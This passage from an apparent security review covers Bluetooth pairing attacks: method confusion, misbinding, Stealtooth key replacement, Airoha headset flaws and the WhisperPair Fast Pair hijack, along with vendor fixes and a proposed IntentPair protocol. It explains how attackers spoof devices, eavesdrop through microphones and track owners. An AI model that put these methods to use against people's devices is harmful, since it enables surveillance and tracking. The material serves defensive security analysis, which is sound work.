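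The Bluetooth SIG agreed in March 2020 that the attack was viable but approved no change to the protocol, because the proposed fixes weren't compatible with existing products. In its public statement, it instead advises developers to warn users, on screen or in the manual, against entering the comparison number on the other device or anywhere else. It describes typing the number into the other device as the user's error, which is hard to reconcile with the study, in which 37 people did this because the devices appeared to ask for it.

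The statement also mentions a case that the odd-and-even scheme doesn't fully cover. If the owner presses "yes" on the device showing the number, that device bonds with the attacker even if the passkey fails on the other device. Bonding with just one of the two may be enough to steal a phone's contacts.

Bluetooth SIG's *Embargoed Security Notice to Members Regarding the “Pairing Mode Confusion in BR/EDR”* describes a related confusion involving the old PIN procedure. The user types one six-digit code into two devices, one of which treats it as an old-style PIN. Charlie finds the PIN on the spot by trying every possibility, then uses it as the passkey for the other device. Two devices that both require Secure Connections are safe from this attack. For other devices, the advice is again to use clearer wording.

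Method confusion has been difficult to fix properly. In 2023 Shi's group proposed following each check with a second six-digit code that depends on the pairing model in use. Von Tschirschnitz, Peuckert and colleagues broke this fix in *Rediscovering Method Confusion in Proposed Security Fixes for Bluetooth* (2025) by running the patched comparison with one device and two ordinary passkey pairings in a row with the other, so that the user carries two numbers across instead of one.

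Their own replacement requires both comparisons to finish within a fixed period, 20 seconds by default. A device that has accepted a typed number can't start another pairing until that period is over, so the user can't type the second number in time. The team proved this design secure, but the proof assumes that users follow fixed rules and covers only pairings between two updated devices. Shi and colleagues have since reported another variant, which they call PE (Passkey Entry) confusion.

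### Warnings after the fact

After method confusion, Charlie still has to stay between the phone and the watch, because authentication fails if the phone ever connects to the real watch directly. Version 5.2 of the Bluetooth standard requires the device to tell the user about the failure if the key was stored from a permanent pairing.

Classen and Hollick (2021), in *Happy MitM*, tested whether devices do this. On an iPhone and a Samsung phone, they intercepted the command that passes the stored key to the Bluetooth chip and substituted a wrong key. On Linux, they edited the file that stores the key. These methods made a radio attack unnecessary. They then connected to other devices and watched both screens.

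| System | What the user saw | Old key afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Android (Google) | The device vanished from the list of paired devices | Deleted |
| Android (Samsung) | "Couldn't connect." | Kept |
| iOS | "Connection Unsuccessful" | Kept |
| macOS | Buttons turned blue for two or three seconds | Kept |
| Ubuntu with Gnome | Buttons turned blue briefly | Kept |
| Windows 10, connecting to a phone | "An unexpected error occurred. Please contact your system administrator." | Kept |

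None of these systems warned of a security problem, nor did any of the headphones, keyboards or fitness trackers tested. Samsung phones and iPhones showed the same message as for a device that was switched off. The chip that started the connection reported the failure to the operating system, which didn't pass it on to the user.

Google's version was the most dangerous because it deleted a valid key. An attacker who could make authentication fail once could remove an existing pairing and wait for the owner to pair again. When Classen and Hollick reported their findings, Apple, Google and Samsung promised warnings in a future release but classed them as feature requests. Microsoft said it would not change its messages.

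Google changed this behaviour in Android 16. According to Google's Android Developers documentation, earlier versions removed the old pairing and began a new one automatically. Android 16 disconnects, keeps the old key and shows a dialog about the lost bond, with instructions to pair again. Android Developers' *API Diff Specification* (2025) lists further additions in version 36.1 of the Android API, including separate codes for failed authentication and incoming pairing requests.

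This is a real improvement, but the dialog's advice isn't always safe. Pairing again in Charlie's absence gets rid of him if he has merely lost contact, but it gives him another chance if he caused the failure to provoke a new pairing. Like SSH's key warnings, nearly all of these dialogs will have harmless causes, such as a reset pair of headphones, so people may learn to dismiss them as they do repeated approval requests from agents.

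Re-pairing is also a weak point. *BLERP* (Sacchetti and Antonioli, 2026) explains that Bluetooth LE lets paired devices repeat the pairing procedure to change their security level. Antonioli reports four attacks on this feature that need at most one click and work even against authenticated pairings. As far as he knows, the Bluetooth SIG doesn't plan to fix them.

### Misbinding

A warning about mismatched keys doesn't protect the user if the keys match but the wrong device holds one of them. Sethi and colleagues call this misbinding and showed that it affects Bluetooth under every association model.

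Suppose an owner wants to pair her phone with her laptop, which has malware on it. Charlie, the attacker, has his own laptop in the next room. The malware stops the owner's laptop from announcing itself, and Charlie gives his laptop the same name. The owner picks that name on her phone. The phone and Charlie's laptop then run a genuine Numeric Comparison with each other, and both compute 615027. Charlie sends the number to the malware, which shows it in a fake pairing window on the owner's screen. She sees that the numbers on her phone and laptop match and presses "yes" on both. Charlie presses "yes" on his laptop, and her phone pairs with it.

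When Sethi and colleagues implemented the attack, the malware was a full-screen app that received the code over a mobile data connection. The other two devices were ordinary. The attacker only had to control what one device displayed, which takes much less skill than altering radio traffic.

This attack works because Charlie controls the laptop's screen, which the owner relies on as her second channel. She assumes that the laptop displays the result of its own key exchange, but it doesn't. The attack succeeds even though she does the comparison correctly and nobody replaces a key in transit.

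Internet protocols prevent misbinding by tying each party's name to the session key. This isn't enough for device pairing, because the owner usually has no name in mind. She means "this laptop here", which a message can't express. Her phone could correctly show the serial number of the laptop it had paired with, and she still wouldn't know whether it was the one in front of her.

Sethi and colleagues wondered why earlier formal analyses had missed the problem. They built a ProVerif model that recorded which two devices the user intended to pair, and used it to find five variants of the attack. In one, which they call double misbinding, two honest people each try to pair a good device with a compromised one, and the two good devices end up paired with each other.

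How much harm this does is less clear, and Sethi and colleagues do not exaggerate it. Malware on the laptop could do much the same by accepting the pairing itself and forwarding the data. For Charlie, the advantage of misbinding is that it outlasts the malware. Even if the owner wipes or destroys her laptop, her phone will still be paired with Charlie's laptop. No authentication failure will alert her, because the two devices share a key.

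A second channel therefore verifies a key only if the person knows what they are comparing and the endpoint is the one they mean.

### Whether NFC and QR codes solve it

One defense is to stop asking people to handle numbers. If the phone reads a commitment to the watch's key over NFC or from a QR code, the owner has no number to copy into the wrong box. Von Tschirschnitz and colleagues say that method confusion doesn't apply to out-of-band pairing, and Red Hat, a Linux company, recommends it as a mitigation where devices support it. Apple's watches already pair this way. Out-of-band pairing is a good defense against method confusion if the transfer includes data for checking the key.

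The user's check does little against misbinding. Sethi and colleagues tested EAP-NOOB, a protocol that registers new devices such as cameras with a server on a wireless network. The owner logs in to the server, gets a QR code and holds it up to her new camera. If the camera is compromised, it sends a picture of the code to an attacker, who shows it to his own camera. The server then registers the attacker's camera to the owner's account. His camera needn't be nearby, as long as it can reach a wireless network that uses the same server.

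Misbinding is even simpler in one variant of Wi-Fi's Device Provisioning Protocol. The device's public key is on a printed QR code, so Charlie can misbind the device by replacing the printed code.

Direct transfer may even make misbinding easier in Bluetooth. According to Sethi and colleagues, the hardest practical step in attacking Numeric Comparison is getting the owner to choose the wrong device from the list. An out-of-band message contains the device's address, so a compromised device could supply the address and commitment of Charlie's device instead of its own. The owner then wouldn't choose from a list.

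To catch misbinding, the owner needs to know which device to expect. Sethi and colleagues favour keeping a record of each device's serial number from the day of purchase. During pairing, the phone would show the other device's serial number, cryptographically tied to the key exchange, and the owner would check it against the record. Bluetooth's verification codes would have to change to support this. A company may already keep such records, but few households do. Sethi and colleagues suggest that the cloud accounts in which manufacturers register devices could serve as the record instead.

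## Stealtooth: headphones that replace a trusted key without telling anyone

Once two Bluetooth devices share a link key, they reconnect automatically. For convenience, some headphones also put themselves into pairing mode, the state in which a device may accept a new partner, when they can't reach the phone or laptop they've already paired with. Normally the owner has to start pairing mode, for instance by holding down a button. *Stealtooth* (Kimura, Kuzuno and colleagues at Kobe University, 2025) calls the self-starting version automatic pairing mode and shows that it lets a stranger replace the link key of a laptop the owner has already paired, with no prompt or notice on either device.

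Stealtooth describes a flaw discovered in an everyday situation. Someone pairs a headset with a laptop and a phone, uses it with the laptop for a video call, and then switches off the headset and laptop. Later she switches the headset on to hear music from her phone. If a nearby device is using the laptop's name and address, the headset pairs with it before the phone's connection request arrives.

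### From a failed check to a new pairing

Suppose Charlie's device has taken on the laptop's name and Bluetooth address. Neither is secret, so the link key is supposed to prove the device's identity. When paired devices reconnect, one sends a random number and the other has to return a value computed from that number and the key. Charlie doesn't have the key, so the authentication fails, as it should.

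The vulnerable headsets then pair with the same device anyway. Kimura and colleagues found that this happens in two ways, depending on which side opens the connection. Some headsets connect to the device with the laptop's address and, when authentication fails, go straight on to pair with it, so Charlie only has to be present. Others disconnect after the failure and enter pairing mode. Charlie has learned the headset's address from its connection attempt, so he connects to it, still posing as the laptop, and asks to pair. The headset agrees despite the failed authentication and doesn't check how secure the new pairing is.

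Either way, the headset replaces the laptop's link key with a new one. The new key comes from a normal key exchange and is strong, but Charlie has it. Headphones usually pair by Just Works, so there is no comparison step that would expose him. Even if the owner had first paired the headset carefully, such as over NFC, the headset would replace that checked key with an unchecked one.

This also undoes the main benefit of trust on first use, because with automatic pairing, every failed check leads to a new first contact. Charlie can come on any later day when the laptop is off, so he needn't be nearby when the owner first pairs her headphones.

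### Ten headsets

The researchers paired each headset with a Microsoft Surface laptop running Windows 11. They then gave the laptop's name and address to a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer, using the Bluetooth software that comes with its operating system. This part of the work needed no attack code. Eight of the ten headsets replaced the key.

| Headset | Key replaced? | Who starts the new pairing | Man-in-the-middle extension |
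|---|---|---|---|
| Sony WH-1000XM5, WF-1000XM5 | Yes | Headset | Worked, relay only in part |
| Sony WH-1000XM4, WF-1000XM4 | Yes | Attacker | Worked, relay only in part |
| Anker Soundcore Space One, Edifier W820NB, Tozo NC2, Xiaomi Redmi Buds 6 Pro | Yes | Attacker | No result reported |
| Google Pixel Buds Pro, Bose QuietComfort Ultra Headphones | No | – | – |

Four of the ten products are Sony's, so it is fairer to count makers, which gives five of the seven. Kimura and colleagues say that automatic pairing varies with device type and firmware, and that their findings may not hold for the whole market. The 80% describes their sample and is a poor estimate for headphones in general.

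The paper also attributes the fault to each maker's software rather than the chip, because models with similar MediaTek chips behaved differently. But those models were all vulnerable and differed only in which side started the pairing, and the paper names no chip for six of the ten headsets. The two headsets that resisted the attack, from Google and Bose, are better evidence that makers have a choice, though the paper doesn't explain what those two do instead.

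The attack also requires the laptop to be off or have its Bluetooth switched off, and the owner has to turn the headset on while Charlie is in range. Kimura and colleagues accept that an attacker can't always control these conditions and may have to try several times.

He must also know the laptop's address. The paper treats addresses as public information, but they can be hard to get. According to Insinuator's *Bluetooth Headphone Jacking*, a report from the security firm ERNW, devices generally don't announce themselves over Bluetooth Classic, the version used here, unless someone has made them discoverable. Finding the address of headphones that aren't discoverable takes special radio equipment, and the same should be true of a laptop. The claim that Stealtooth needs no special tools is therefore more accurate for a colleague or housemate who can look up the address on the laptop than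 for a stranger on a train.

With access to the headset alone, Charlie can send it sound and may be able to use other functions, such as the microphone. The owner may notice that her headphones won't connect when she wants them. When she goes back to the laptop, its old key no longer matches, and she is likely to get one of the vague connection errors that Classen and Hollick recorded. She will probably pair the two again, which repairs the connection but also removes the evidence.

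### Replacing the laptop's key too

To get between the laptop and the headset, Charlie also needs a key with the laptop. Charlie gets it through an attack on power saving that the same researchers describe in *Breaktooth* (Kimura, Kuzuno and colleagues, 2025). An idle headset goes to sleep and drops its connection. The laptop gives no security notice when this happens and then accepts a request to reconnect. Charlie connects under the headset's name and asks to pair using a method with a low security level. The laptop then replaces the old key with the new one.

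When the owner wakes the headset, Charlie's second device poses as the laptop, and the headset replaces its key as before. Charlie now has the keys he needs for both sides. Unlike in method confusion, he doesn't need to jam anything, because he can wait for the headset to fall asleep by itself.

Kimura and colleagues tried this with two Raspberry Pis connected to each other, one for each role, and report results for the four Sony models. They tested three things:

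- **Interception.** They captured the laptop's audio and saved it as a sound file.
- **Substitution.** They played a prepared recording to the headset while taking in the laptop's audio. The two XM5 models accepted this at once. The XM4 models did so only after the attacker disconnected briefly and connected again.
- **Relaying.** The audio travelled from one Raspberry Pi to the other, but the second one couldn't encode it properly for the headset, so it didn't play smoothly.

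The failed relay matters because a man-in-the-middle attack is dangerous largely because the owner doesn't notice it. An owner who presses play and hears silence or someone else's recording will suspect that something is wrong, even if she blames the headphones. According to the paper, the attack can make everything seem to work normally, but the experiment didn't achieve this. The relay failed because of audio encoding rather than Bluetooth's security, so a better-written one would probably work.

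### What a headset should do after a failed check

If the "laptop" gives a wrong answer, Charlie may be posing as it, or the owner may have reinstalled the operating system or deleted the pairing. The headset can't distinguish these cases. Automatic pairing treats the cause as harmless and leaves the headset relying on a name and an address, which anyone can copy.

The link key therefore adds no protection if failing the check leads to a pairing that requires no key, because an attacker without the key can fail the check on purpose. Android had a milder form of this problem before version 16.

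The simplest remedy is for the headset to disconnect, keep the old key and stay out of pairing mode until somebody presses the button. An owner who really has reinstalled her laptop's operating system would then have to hold a button down for a few seconds, and perhaps look up which one. That is a small inconvenience, though it is the kind automatic pairing was meant to spare her. As with the Galaxy Buds, a button press wouldn't verify any key, but it would show that someone holding the headset wants a new pairing now.

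Kimura and colleagues suggest, as the most immediate defence, that a headset tell its owner when it enters pairing mode by itself and when it completes a new pairing. They warn that too many notices could lead to alert fatigue, in which people stop paying attention. This seems likely for the first kind of notice, because the headset enters pairing mode whenever it can't find its partner. Someone who switches between a laptop and a phone might hear the announcement every evening. A notice that a new key has replaced an old one would be much rarer and would mean more, but it only helps if the owner is wearing the headphones.

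Stealtooth also proposes that a device prove it may replace a key before the headset accepts the new one. The paper mentions device-specific challenges, cryptographic proofs and time-limited tokens, but it doesn't work out a design, and it isn't easy to see what the proof would be. The old link key won't work, because a laptop that still has it doesn't need a new one and a laptop that has lost it can't give the proof. The proof has to rely on something that survives the loss of the key. That could be the button press, or confirmation from a second device that the headset already trusts, such as the owner's phone, which could ask on its screen whether she wants to pair the laptop again.

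The paper's third proposal is for the Bluetooth SIG to set common rules for automatic pairing, since each maker now decides when a headset accepts pairing from unknown devices. The paper's conclusion also proposes stricter limits on how long the headset can accept them. A limit would give Charlie less time, but in the first of the two patterns he wouldn't need long because the headset pairs with him immediately.

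Sony has released patches for the models in the study and credited the researchers, but owners would have had trouble telling what the patches fixed. The Walkman Blog's *Sony WH-1000XM5 Firmware Update Version 2.4.1* (2025) reproduces the only item in Sony's change list for the February 2025 update, "Enhances the security features of the system software". The blog attributes the update to a flaw that Kimura's group found, which could be the one behind Stealtooth or the one behind the earlier power-saving attack.

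### Related flaws, and Apple's fixes of November 2026

Sony headphones had been open to unwanted pairing before. *CVE-2020-5589 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), lists eleven Sony models that let anyone in range pair with them and, for example, change the volume. The pattern in Stealtooth also extends beyond headphones with automatic pairing. *CVE-2026-8676* (2026), published by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a Bluetooth LE flaw that lets an attacker delete an existing pairing, pose as the paired device and create a new pairing with weaker security. The details differ, but as in Stealtooth, a new pairing replaces the old one without evidence that both were made with the same device.

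In November 2026 Apple fixed ten vulnerabilities across its systems, including flaws in Bluetooth and AirPlay pairing (Kovacs, 2026, *Bluetooth, AirPlay Pairing Vulnerabilities Patched Across Apple Platforms*). AirPlay is Apple's system for sending sound and video to other devices. According to Apple's description in Intruder's *CVE-2026-113968* (2026), the AirPlay flaw might let an attacker in Bluetooth range get past the limit on pairing code attempts.

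This flaw differs from Stealtooth because the attacker still has to find the right code. It removes only the limit on guessing, but short codes get most of their security from that limit. If a code has four digits and the device allows five attempts, a guesser has a 1 in 2,000 chance of success. If the code stays the same and attempts are unlimited, the guesser succeeds within 10,000 tries. With both flaws, the attacker faces no penalty for failing a check.

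An Android flaw from June 2026 comes closer to silent pairing. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-0097* (2026), a logic error allowed a Bluetooth LE device to be paired without the user taking part. Android was meant to ask the user first, whereas the makers of the Stealtooth headsets deliberately left that step out to make pairing easier.

### The Airoha flaw

Other headphones accept unknown devices even when no check has failed. Airoha makes Bluetooth chips for headphones and supplies the software kit that manufacturers use to build their products. The German company ERNW announced in Insinuator's *Security Advisory* (2025) that many of these products accept connections from devices they have never paired with. The flaw in Bluetooth Classic is CVE-2025-20701. ERNW confirmed at least one of three related flaws in 29 products, from cheap earbuds to the flagship models of well-known brands.

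An attacker within about ten metres can connect to such headphones and listen through their microphone. If the owner is playing music, the connection usually drops and she notices, so headphones that are switched on but idle make a better target.

Another of the three flaws concerns a factory debugging protocol that lets a stranger read the headphones' memory, including their stored link keys. ERNW copied a key this way, used it to impersonate the headphones to the owner's phone and made the phone place a call. Under the right conditions, they could then listen to conversations near the phone. Unlike Stealtooth, which produces an error because the keys stop matching, this attack produces none because the copied key is correct. ERNW therefore advises people at particular risk who stop using their headphones to delete the pairing from their phone as well.

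All four Sony models in the Stealtooth test are also on ERNW's list. This slightly complicates the Stealtooth results, because headphones that accept any unknown device would also accept one impersonating a laptop. That might explain the results for the XM4 models, but it can't explain those for the two XM5 models, which started the new pairing themselves. Repeating the test with an unfamiliar name and address would have shown whether the XM4 models accept any device or only one that impersonates the laptop.

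Airoha corrected its software kit fairly quickly once it had answered ERNW. The correction then had to pass through each manufacturer to each pair of headphones:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 March 2025 | ERNW reports the flaws to Airoha |
| 27 May 2025 | Airoha replies for the first time |
| 4 June 2025 | Airoha sends manufacturers a corrected software kit |
| 26 June 2025 | ERNW publishes its advisory and knows of no corrected headphones |
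| 16 June 2026 | Apple releases a fix for Beats Studio Buds |
| 8 September 2026 | CERT/CC warns that owners of older Skullcandy Dime 3 earbuds can't install the fix |

Some manufacturers didn't know the flaw affected them because they had bought the Bluetooth part of their product from a contractor and didn't know it contained an Airoha chip. A few had avoided part of the problem. Jabra's Elite 8 Active earbuds required pairing over Bluetooth Classic, and ERNW assumes that vendors like Jabra had adapted the kit's code or changed its default settings. Bose's QuietComfort Earbuds required pairing only sometimes.

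Apple installs the Beats update automatically while the earbuds are paired with an iPhone, iPad or Mac and in range of it, so most owners with an Apple device don't need to do anything. Apple's *About the security content of Beats Firmware Update 1B211* (2026) describes a narrower danger than ERNW did. It says an attacker might listen through earbuds that are not yet paired and are seeking a device to pair with. Either the Beats were less exposed than other products or Apple described only part of the problem.

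CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of security flaws, found that Skullcandy Dime 3 earbuds with firmware 1.0.0.28 will pair with a new device at any time, even if the owner has not touched them or put them into pairing mode. The earbuds then store an attacker's device as trusted, and it can reconnect whenever it is in range (*Skullcandy Dime 3 wireless earbuds contain an unauthenticated Bluetooth pairing vulnerability*, 2026).

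The earbuds do play a message, "New device paired", one of the notices Kimura and colleagues recommend. It comes after the pairing succeeds, too late for the owner to refuse, and she won't hear it if the earbuds are lying on a table. It is still better than the silence of the Stealtooth headsets, because an owner who hears it knows something has happened.

Firmware 1.0.0.30 contains the fix, but Skullcandy's app can't update this model, and CERT/CC knows of no other way for owners to install it. Fifteen months after Airoha corrected its kit, the only sure way to avoid the flaw in those units was to stop using them.

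## WhisperPair: accessories that accept strangers outside pairing mode

Google Fast Pair gives headphones without a screen a check that Just Works lacks. The owner puts the headphones into pairing mode and taps a notification on her phone, and the two devices compare the six-digit numbers themselves by radio. Google introduced the service in 2017, and Sony, JBL, Bose and other large brands build it into their products. In *One Tap to Hijack Them All*, Duttagupta, Wyns and colleagues at KU Leuven in Belgium found that many of these products also accept a stranger's phone or laptop at any time, even while the owner is wearing them. They call the attack WhisperPair.

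### How the devices compare the numbers

When a maker registers a new model, Google issues a 24-bit Model ID and a pair of keys. Every unit of the model contains the same private key, and phones download the matching public key from Google. Pairing with a new phone then goes like this:

1. In pairing mode, the headphones broadcast their Model ID over Bluetooth LE. The phone looks up the model's public key and shows the notification.
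2. When the owner taps it, the phone generates a fresh key pair of its own. It combines its new private key with the model's public key by elliptic-curve Diffie–Hellman, hashes the result and keeps the first 128 bits. This is the session key, $K$.
3. The phone sends its new public key and a request encrypted with $K$. The request contains the headphones' current LE address and a random number.
4. The headphones compute the same $K$ from their private key and the phone's public key. They decrypt the request, look for their own address in it and reply with the address they use on Bluetooth Classic.
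5. The two devices start a Bluetooth Classic pairing by Numeric Comparison, and each computes its six-digit number.
6. The phone encrypts its number with $K$ and sends it over LE. The headphones send theirs back the same way. Each side confirms the pairing only if the numbers match.
7. The phone sends a random 128-bit account key, again encrypted with $K$, and the headphones store it. The owner's other devices can use this key to pair later without anyone pressing a button.

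For step 5 to work, Google's *Fast Pair Procedure* has headphones with no input or output falsely declare a display and yes/no buttons, because they would normally end up with Just Works. The headphones must also end the pairing if the phone declares that it has no input or output.

The automated comparison detects an attacker who replaces the public keys. Suppose Charlie replaces both keys during step 5, so that the phone computes 838762 and the headphones compute 204519. To hide the difference, he would have to change the encrypted number that the phone receives in step 6, and he can't do that without the phone's $K$. Computing $K$ requires either the phone's new private key or the one stored in the headphones. The phone therefore detects him as reliably as a careful owner would, and it never skips the comparison.

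It works in only one direction, however. According to Google's *Fast Pair Service*, a new phone verifies that the accessory has the model's private key. The accessory cannot verify the phone in a comparable way, because anyone can download the public key and generate the phone's half of the exchange.

The phone also cannot distinguish between units of the same model, because they would all pass the same test. Someone who extracted the private key from one unit could impersonate any unit of that model. Google strongly recommends that makers keep the key in a secure chip and warns that a leak would make man-in-the-middle attacks possible.

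Google concedes that sending the numbers by radio is "a slight compromise on MITM protection" and doesn't allow it for devices with a screen or keyboard. Google would have preferred Bluetooth's Out of Band model, but that model isn't available to Fast Pair on some of the Android versions Google wanted to support.

Automating the comparison also removes evidence that the owner is present and wants the pairing, which she gives when she reads two numbers and presses "yes". When two programs compare the numbers, a match shows only that nobody sits between them. If Charlie's laptop takes the phone's role, it connects directly to the accessory and the numbers match. Any evidence that the owner wanted the pairing then has to come from her putting the accessory in pairing mode.

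### One line in the procedure

Ordinary Bluetooth Classic headphones can ignore new devices altogether when they aren't in pairing mode, but Fast Pair headphones can't, because the owner's tablet should be able to connect using her account key while the headphones are in normal use. Duttagupta, Antonijević and colleagues point out in their 2026 conference slides, *WhisperPair*, that the accessory therefore keeps broadcasting and its pairing service stays open to requests.

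The firmware has to sort these requests by whether they include a public key. A request that includes one comes from an unknown phone. A request without one should come from a device that has an account key, so the headphones try each stored key until one decrypts it. Google's procedure for unknown phones includes the rule "If the device is not in pairing mode, ignore the write and exit."

The cryptography doesn't depend on that line. The headphones' private key never changes and the phone supplies its own public key, so both sides get the same $K$ whether or not anyone has pressed the button. If a maker leaves out the check, the firmware decrypts and answers the stranger's request, the six-digit numbers match, and the two devices end up with a strong link key.

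The omission also causes no trouble in normal use. An owner puts the headphones into pairing mode before adding a new phone, so pairing succeeds with or without the check. A developer could use the product for years without noticing that the check was missing.

### Twenty-five accessories

The KU Leuven team tested 25 certified earbuds, headphones and speakers, which came from 16 vendors and used 17 different Bluetooth chipsets. They connected each one to an Android phone, left it out of pairing mode and tried to pair a Raspberry Pi 4 with it.

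The WhisperPair researchers first needed the public key for each accessory model. They intercepted an Android phone's traffic and found the Google service that supplies the keys. There are only about 16.8 million possible Model IDs, so they could query the service for every one and compile a complete list of certified models. Google limited the number of requests from each internet address, so they used several addresses. An attacker can then read the Model ID from the accessory or, if that fails, work it out from the product name that most accessories broadcast.

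The test was a single request containing a fresh public key. A correct accessory ignores it, but a vulnerable one replies with its Bluetooth Classic address, which is otherwise hard to find. The team then completed the pairing and wrote an account key.

Seventeen of the 25 accessories (68%) accepted the Raspberry Pi. Grouping the results by chip manufacturer shows a pattern:

| Chip manufacturer | Accessories tested | Accepted a stranger |
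|---|---|---|
| Qualcomm | 8 | 2 |
| MediaTek | 6 | 5 |
| Airoha | 4 | 4 |
| Bestechnic | 3 | 3 |
| Actions | 2 | 1 |
| Google | 1 | 1 |
| Realtek | 1 | 1 |

Duttagupta and colleagues suggest that Qualcomm's products follow the specification more faithfully. That may be true, but products with the same chip had different results. JBL's Live 775 NC headphones and HP's Poly VFree 60 earbuds use the same Qualcomm chip, and only the JBL headphones accepted the stranger. JBL's Clip 5 and Flip 6 speakers also share a chip, and only the Clip 5 failed. Price didn't predict the results either. Sony's flagship WH-1000XM6 failed, while the Poly earbuds, at less than half the price, passed. Google's own Pixel Buds Pro 2 failed fastest, in just under seven seconds.

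The team chose products to cover a variety of chips and makers, so 68% isn't an estimate of the share of all Fast Pair accessories in use that are vulnerable. The often-repeated figure of hundreds of millions of affected users or devices is extrapolated from these tests and from makers' reuse of the same firmware in many products. The fault was clearly widespread, though, since SecurityWeek lists ten makers with vulnerable products.

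The researchers ran each attack five times and averaged the times. The median was about 10 seconds at 14 metres, the size of their test hall, and thirteen of the seventeen accessories took less than 13 seconds. Shorter distances gave the same times, so the attack probably works from further away. The paper's text gives a range of 6 to 35 seconds, but its table lists averages of 36.2 seconds for the JBL Clip 5 and 38.8 for the Nothing Ear (a).

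The attack also gave access to the microphone on all 15 hijacked products that had one. The researchers report microphone access on every hijacked device, but their table marks the microphone as unsupported on the Clip 5 and Logitech's Wonderboom 4, and TechSpot confirms that the Wonderboom has none.

How much the owner notices depends on the model. Headphones that can hold only one connection dropped her phone. Some that can hold several kept playing from her phone until she paused the music. On all six models that can switch automatically between paired devices, the team used the account key they had written to disconnect the owner's phone and then reconnect it. She would hear a gap of a few seconds, much like an ordinary dropout. Most products also play a short sound.

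Charlie needs less luck here than with Stealtooth, because the owner's laptop doesn't have to be off. He adds his own pairing without replacing hers, so her phone reconnects with the correct key and reports no error. He could connect for a few seconds, record part of a conversation, disconnect and repeat this later.

### Whoever writes the first key owns the headphones

Some accessories also support Find Hub, Google's network for finding lost items. The accessory broadcasts changing identifiers, nearby Android phones report where they detected them, and the owner sees the location in her Google account.

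The accessory marks the first account key it receives as the owner's, and only a factory reset clears the mark. Anyone adding the accessory to Find Hub must authenticate the setup messages with a key derived from that account key.

Android phones write an account key to headphones after pairing, so an Android user normally becomes the registered owner of her headphones on the first day. iPhones don't take part in Fast Pair and write no key. An iPhone user may therefore wear her headphones for a year with no owner registered, and the first stranger who pairs with them can become the owner.

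This is trust on first use without its main advantage, which is limiting the danger to one contact. Here the danger lasts until somebody writes a key, which the real owner may never do.

Four of the tested models, the Pixel Buds Pro 2 and three from Sony, support Find Hub. The researchers reset each one, paired it with a device that didn't run Android and then attacked it, using an Android phone for the last stage. The phone automatically offered to add the accessory to Find Hub, and all four ended up in the attacker's account.

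In one trial, the researchers tracked an iPhone user who was wearing the Pixel Buds, and the attacker's map immediately showed a live location. Apple and Google's joint system for warning people about unknown trackers did alert the user, but only after about 48 hours, when the user had been tracked through several cities. The alert also named the wearer's own earbuds, so many people would take it for a mistake. One trial isn't enough to establish the usual delay, which is several hours or days according to the researchers' website, WhisperPair.

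### Why certification missed it

Google requires makers to test each Fast Pair product with its Validator app and then send samples to an approved laboratory before the product can be sold. All the vulnerable products had passed this testing.

The March 2025 version of Google's *Fast Pair 3.2 & 3.3 Certification Guidelines* describes what the laboratories tested. Each reference phone pairs with the accessory 100 times as a new phone and 100 times as a second phone on the same account. For ordinary headphones, at least 95% of the attempts must succeed, and pairing must take no more than 12 seconds on average, or 14 for a pair of earbuds. Other tests cover battery notifications, the personalised name and ringing lost headphones.

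Nearly all of these tests check that permitted actions work. None checks whether an accessory outside pairing mode refuses a request from an unknown phone, so an accessory that accepts such requests scores as well as one that refuses them.

One test requires the tester to confirm, for at least 30 minutes, that the headphones keep broadcasting their account data when they aren't discoverable. WhisperPair works in this state, so sending a single forbidden pairing request during the test would have exposed the flaw.

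The guidelines do include a test that the phone shows no pairing notification for at least a minute when it is two metres from the accessory. This spares people notifications about a neighbour's headphones, but an attacker's software can pair without one, and the KU Leuven team paired from 14 metres away.

The researchers couldn't run the Validator because Google restricts it to manufacturers. They relied on the products that passed and on Google's own account to conclude that it lacked the test. Google told them that it had identified the shortcomings and updated both the app and the laboratory procedures.

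Sources disagree about who was at fault. Google says that some makers didn't fully follow the specification, and MITRE's *CVE-2025-36911*, the official record of the flaw, attributes it to "a logic error in the code". The rule is clear, and eight of the 25 products followed it. Duttagupta and colleagues blame the design as well, because it relies on every maker to correctly program the check that decides whether to accept a stranger. Their argument is stronger, because ten of the 16 makers, including Google, which wrote the rule, got the check wrong in at least one product, and some chip manufacturers' firmware also departed from the specification.

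### What Google changed

The team reported the flaw on 14 August 2025 and agreed to wait 150 days before publishing. Google rated it critical and paid them $15,000, its maximum reward for such a report. According to Knutsson's Fox News report, Google began sending recommended patches to headphone makers in early September and has since patched its own Pixel headphones. The Validator and the certification requirements now include an explicit test of whether an accessory enforces pairing mode.

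Google also changed its servers to stop people from silently adding accessories that had never been paired with an Android device to Find Hub. Google says this completely solves the tracking problem, according to Tom's Guide's *'Hundreds of millions' of Bluetooth earbuds, headphones, and speakers vulnerable to tracking*. But TechSpot reports that the researchers said they got around the change within hours. Even a perfect version would leave the microphone exposed, because pairing doesn't involve the server.

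Only new firmware in the accessory stops the hijacking. Owners can't switch off Fast Pair on the accessory, and updating their phone or disabling its notifications doesn't help. They usually have to install the maker's app to get the update, and many never do. Logitech put its fix into future production runs of the Wonderboom 4, which doesn't protect speakers already sold. Google says it has seen no use of the attack outside the laboratory, though the researchers question how well it could detect attacks on other companies' products.

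### Putting the button press into the key

Duttagupta and colleagues propose a protocol change called IntentPair. The firmware can currently compute the session key at any time, so it must be programmed not to do so outside pairing mode. IntentPair makes the key depend on a random number that exists only in pairing mode.

For a new phone, it works like this:

1. The owner presses the button. The headphones generate a random number $I$ and broadcast it for as long as pairing mode lasts.
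2. The phone and the headphones compute a Diffie–Hellman secret $z$, as they do now.
3. Both derive the session key from $z$ and $I$ together:

$$PRK = \text{Extract}(I, z)$$

$$K = \text{Expand}(PRK, \text{"GFPS–KbP"} \parallel T)$$

4. The phone sends a message protected with $K$, including a tag that only someone with $K$ could have computed. The headphones start the Bluetooth Classic pairing only if the tag is correct.
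5. When pairing mode ends, the headphones erase $I$.

Extract and Expand are the two stages of HKDF, a standard way to turn a shared secret into a key. The text in quotation marks is a fixed label, and $T$ is a record of the declared capabilities and earlier messages. If Charlie alters one of those messages in transit, the two sides get different keys.

If Charlie sends his public key to someone's headphones on a train, both sides can still compute $z$, but the headphones have no $I$ to combine with it. They can't derive $K$, so no message from Charlie can pass step 4.

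The owner's tablet needs another way in, because it should be able to connect without a button press. The headphones send it a random challenge $c$, and it answers with

$$\tau = \text{MAC}_{ak}(c \parallel T)$$

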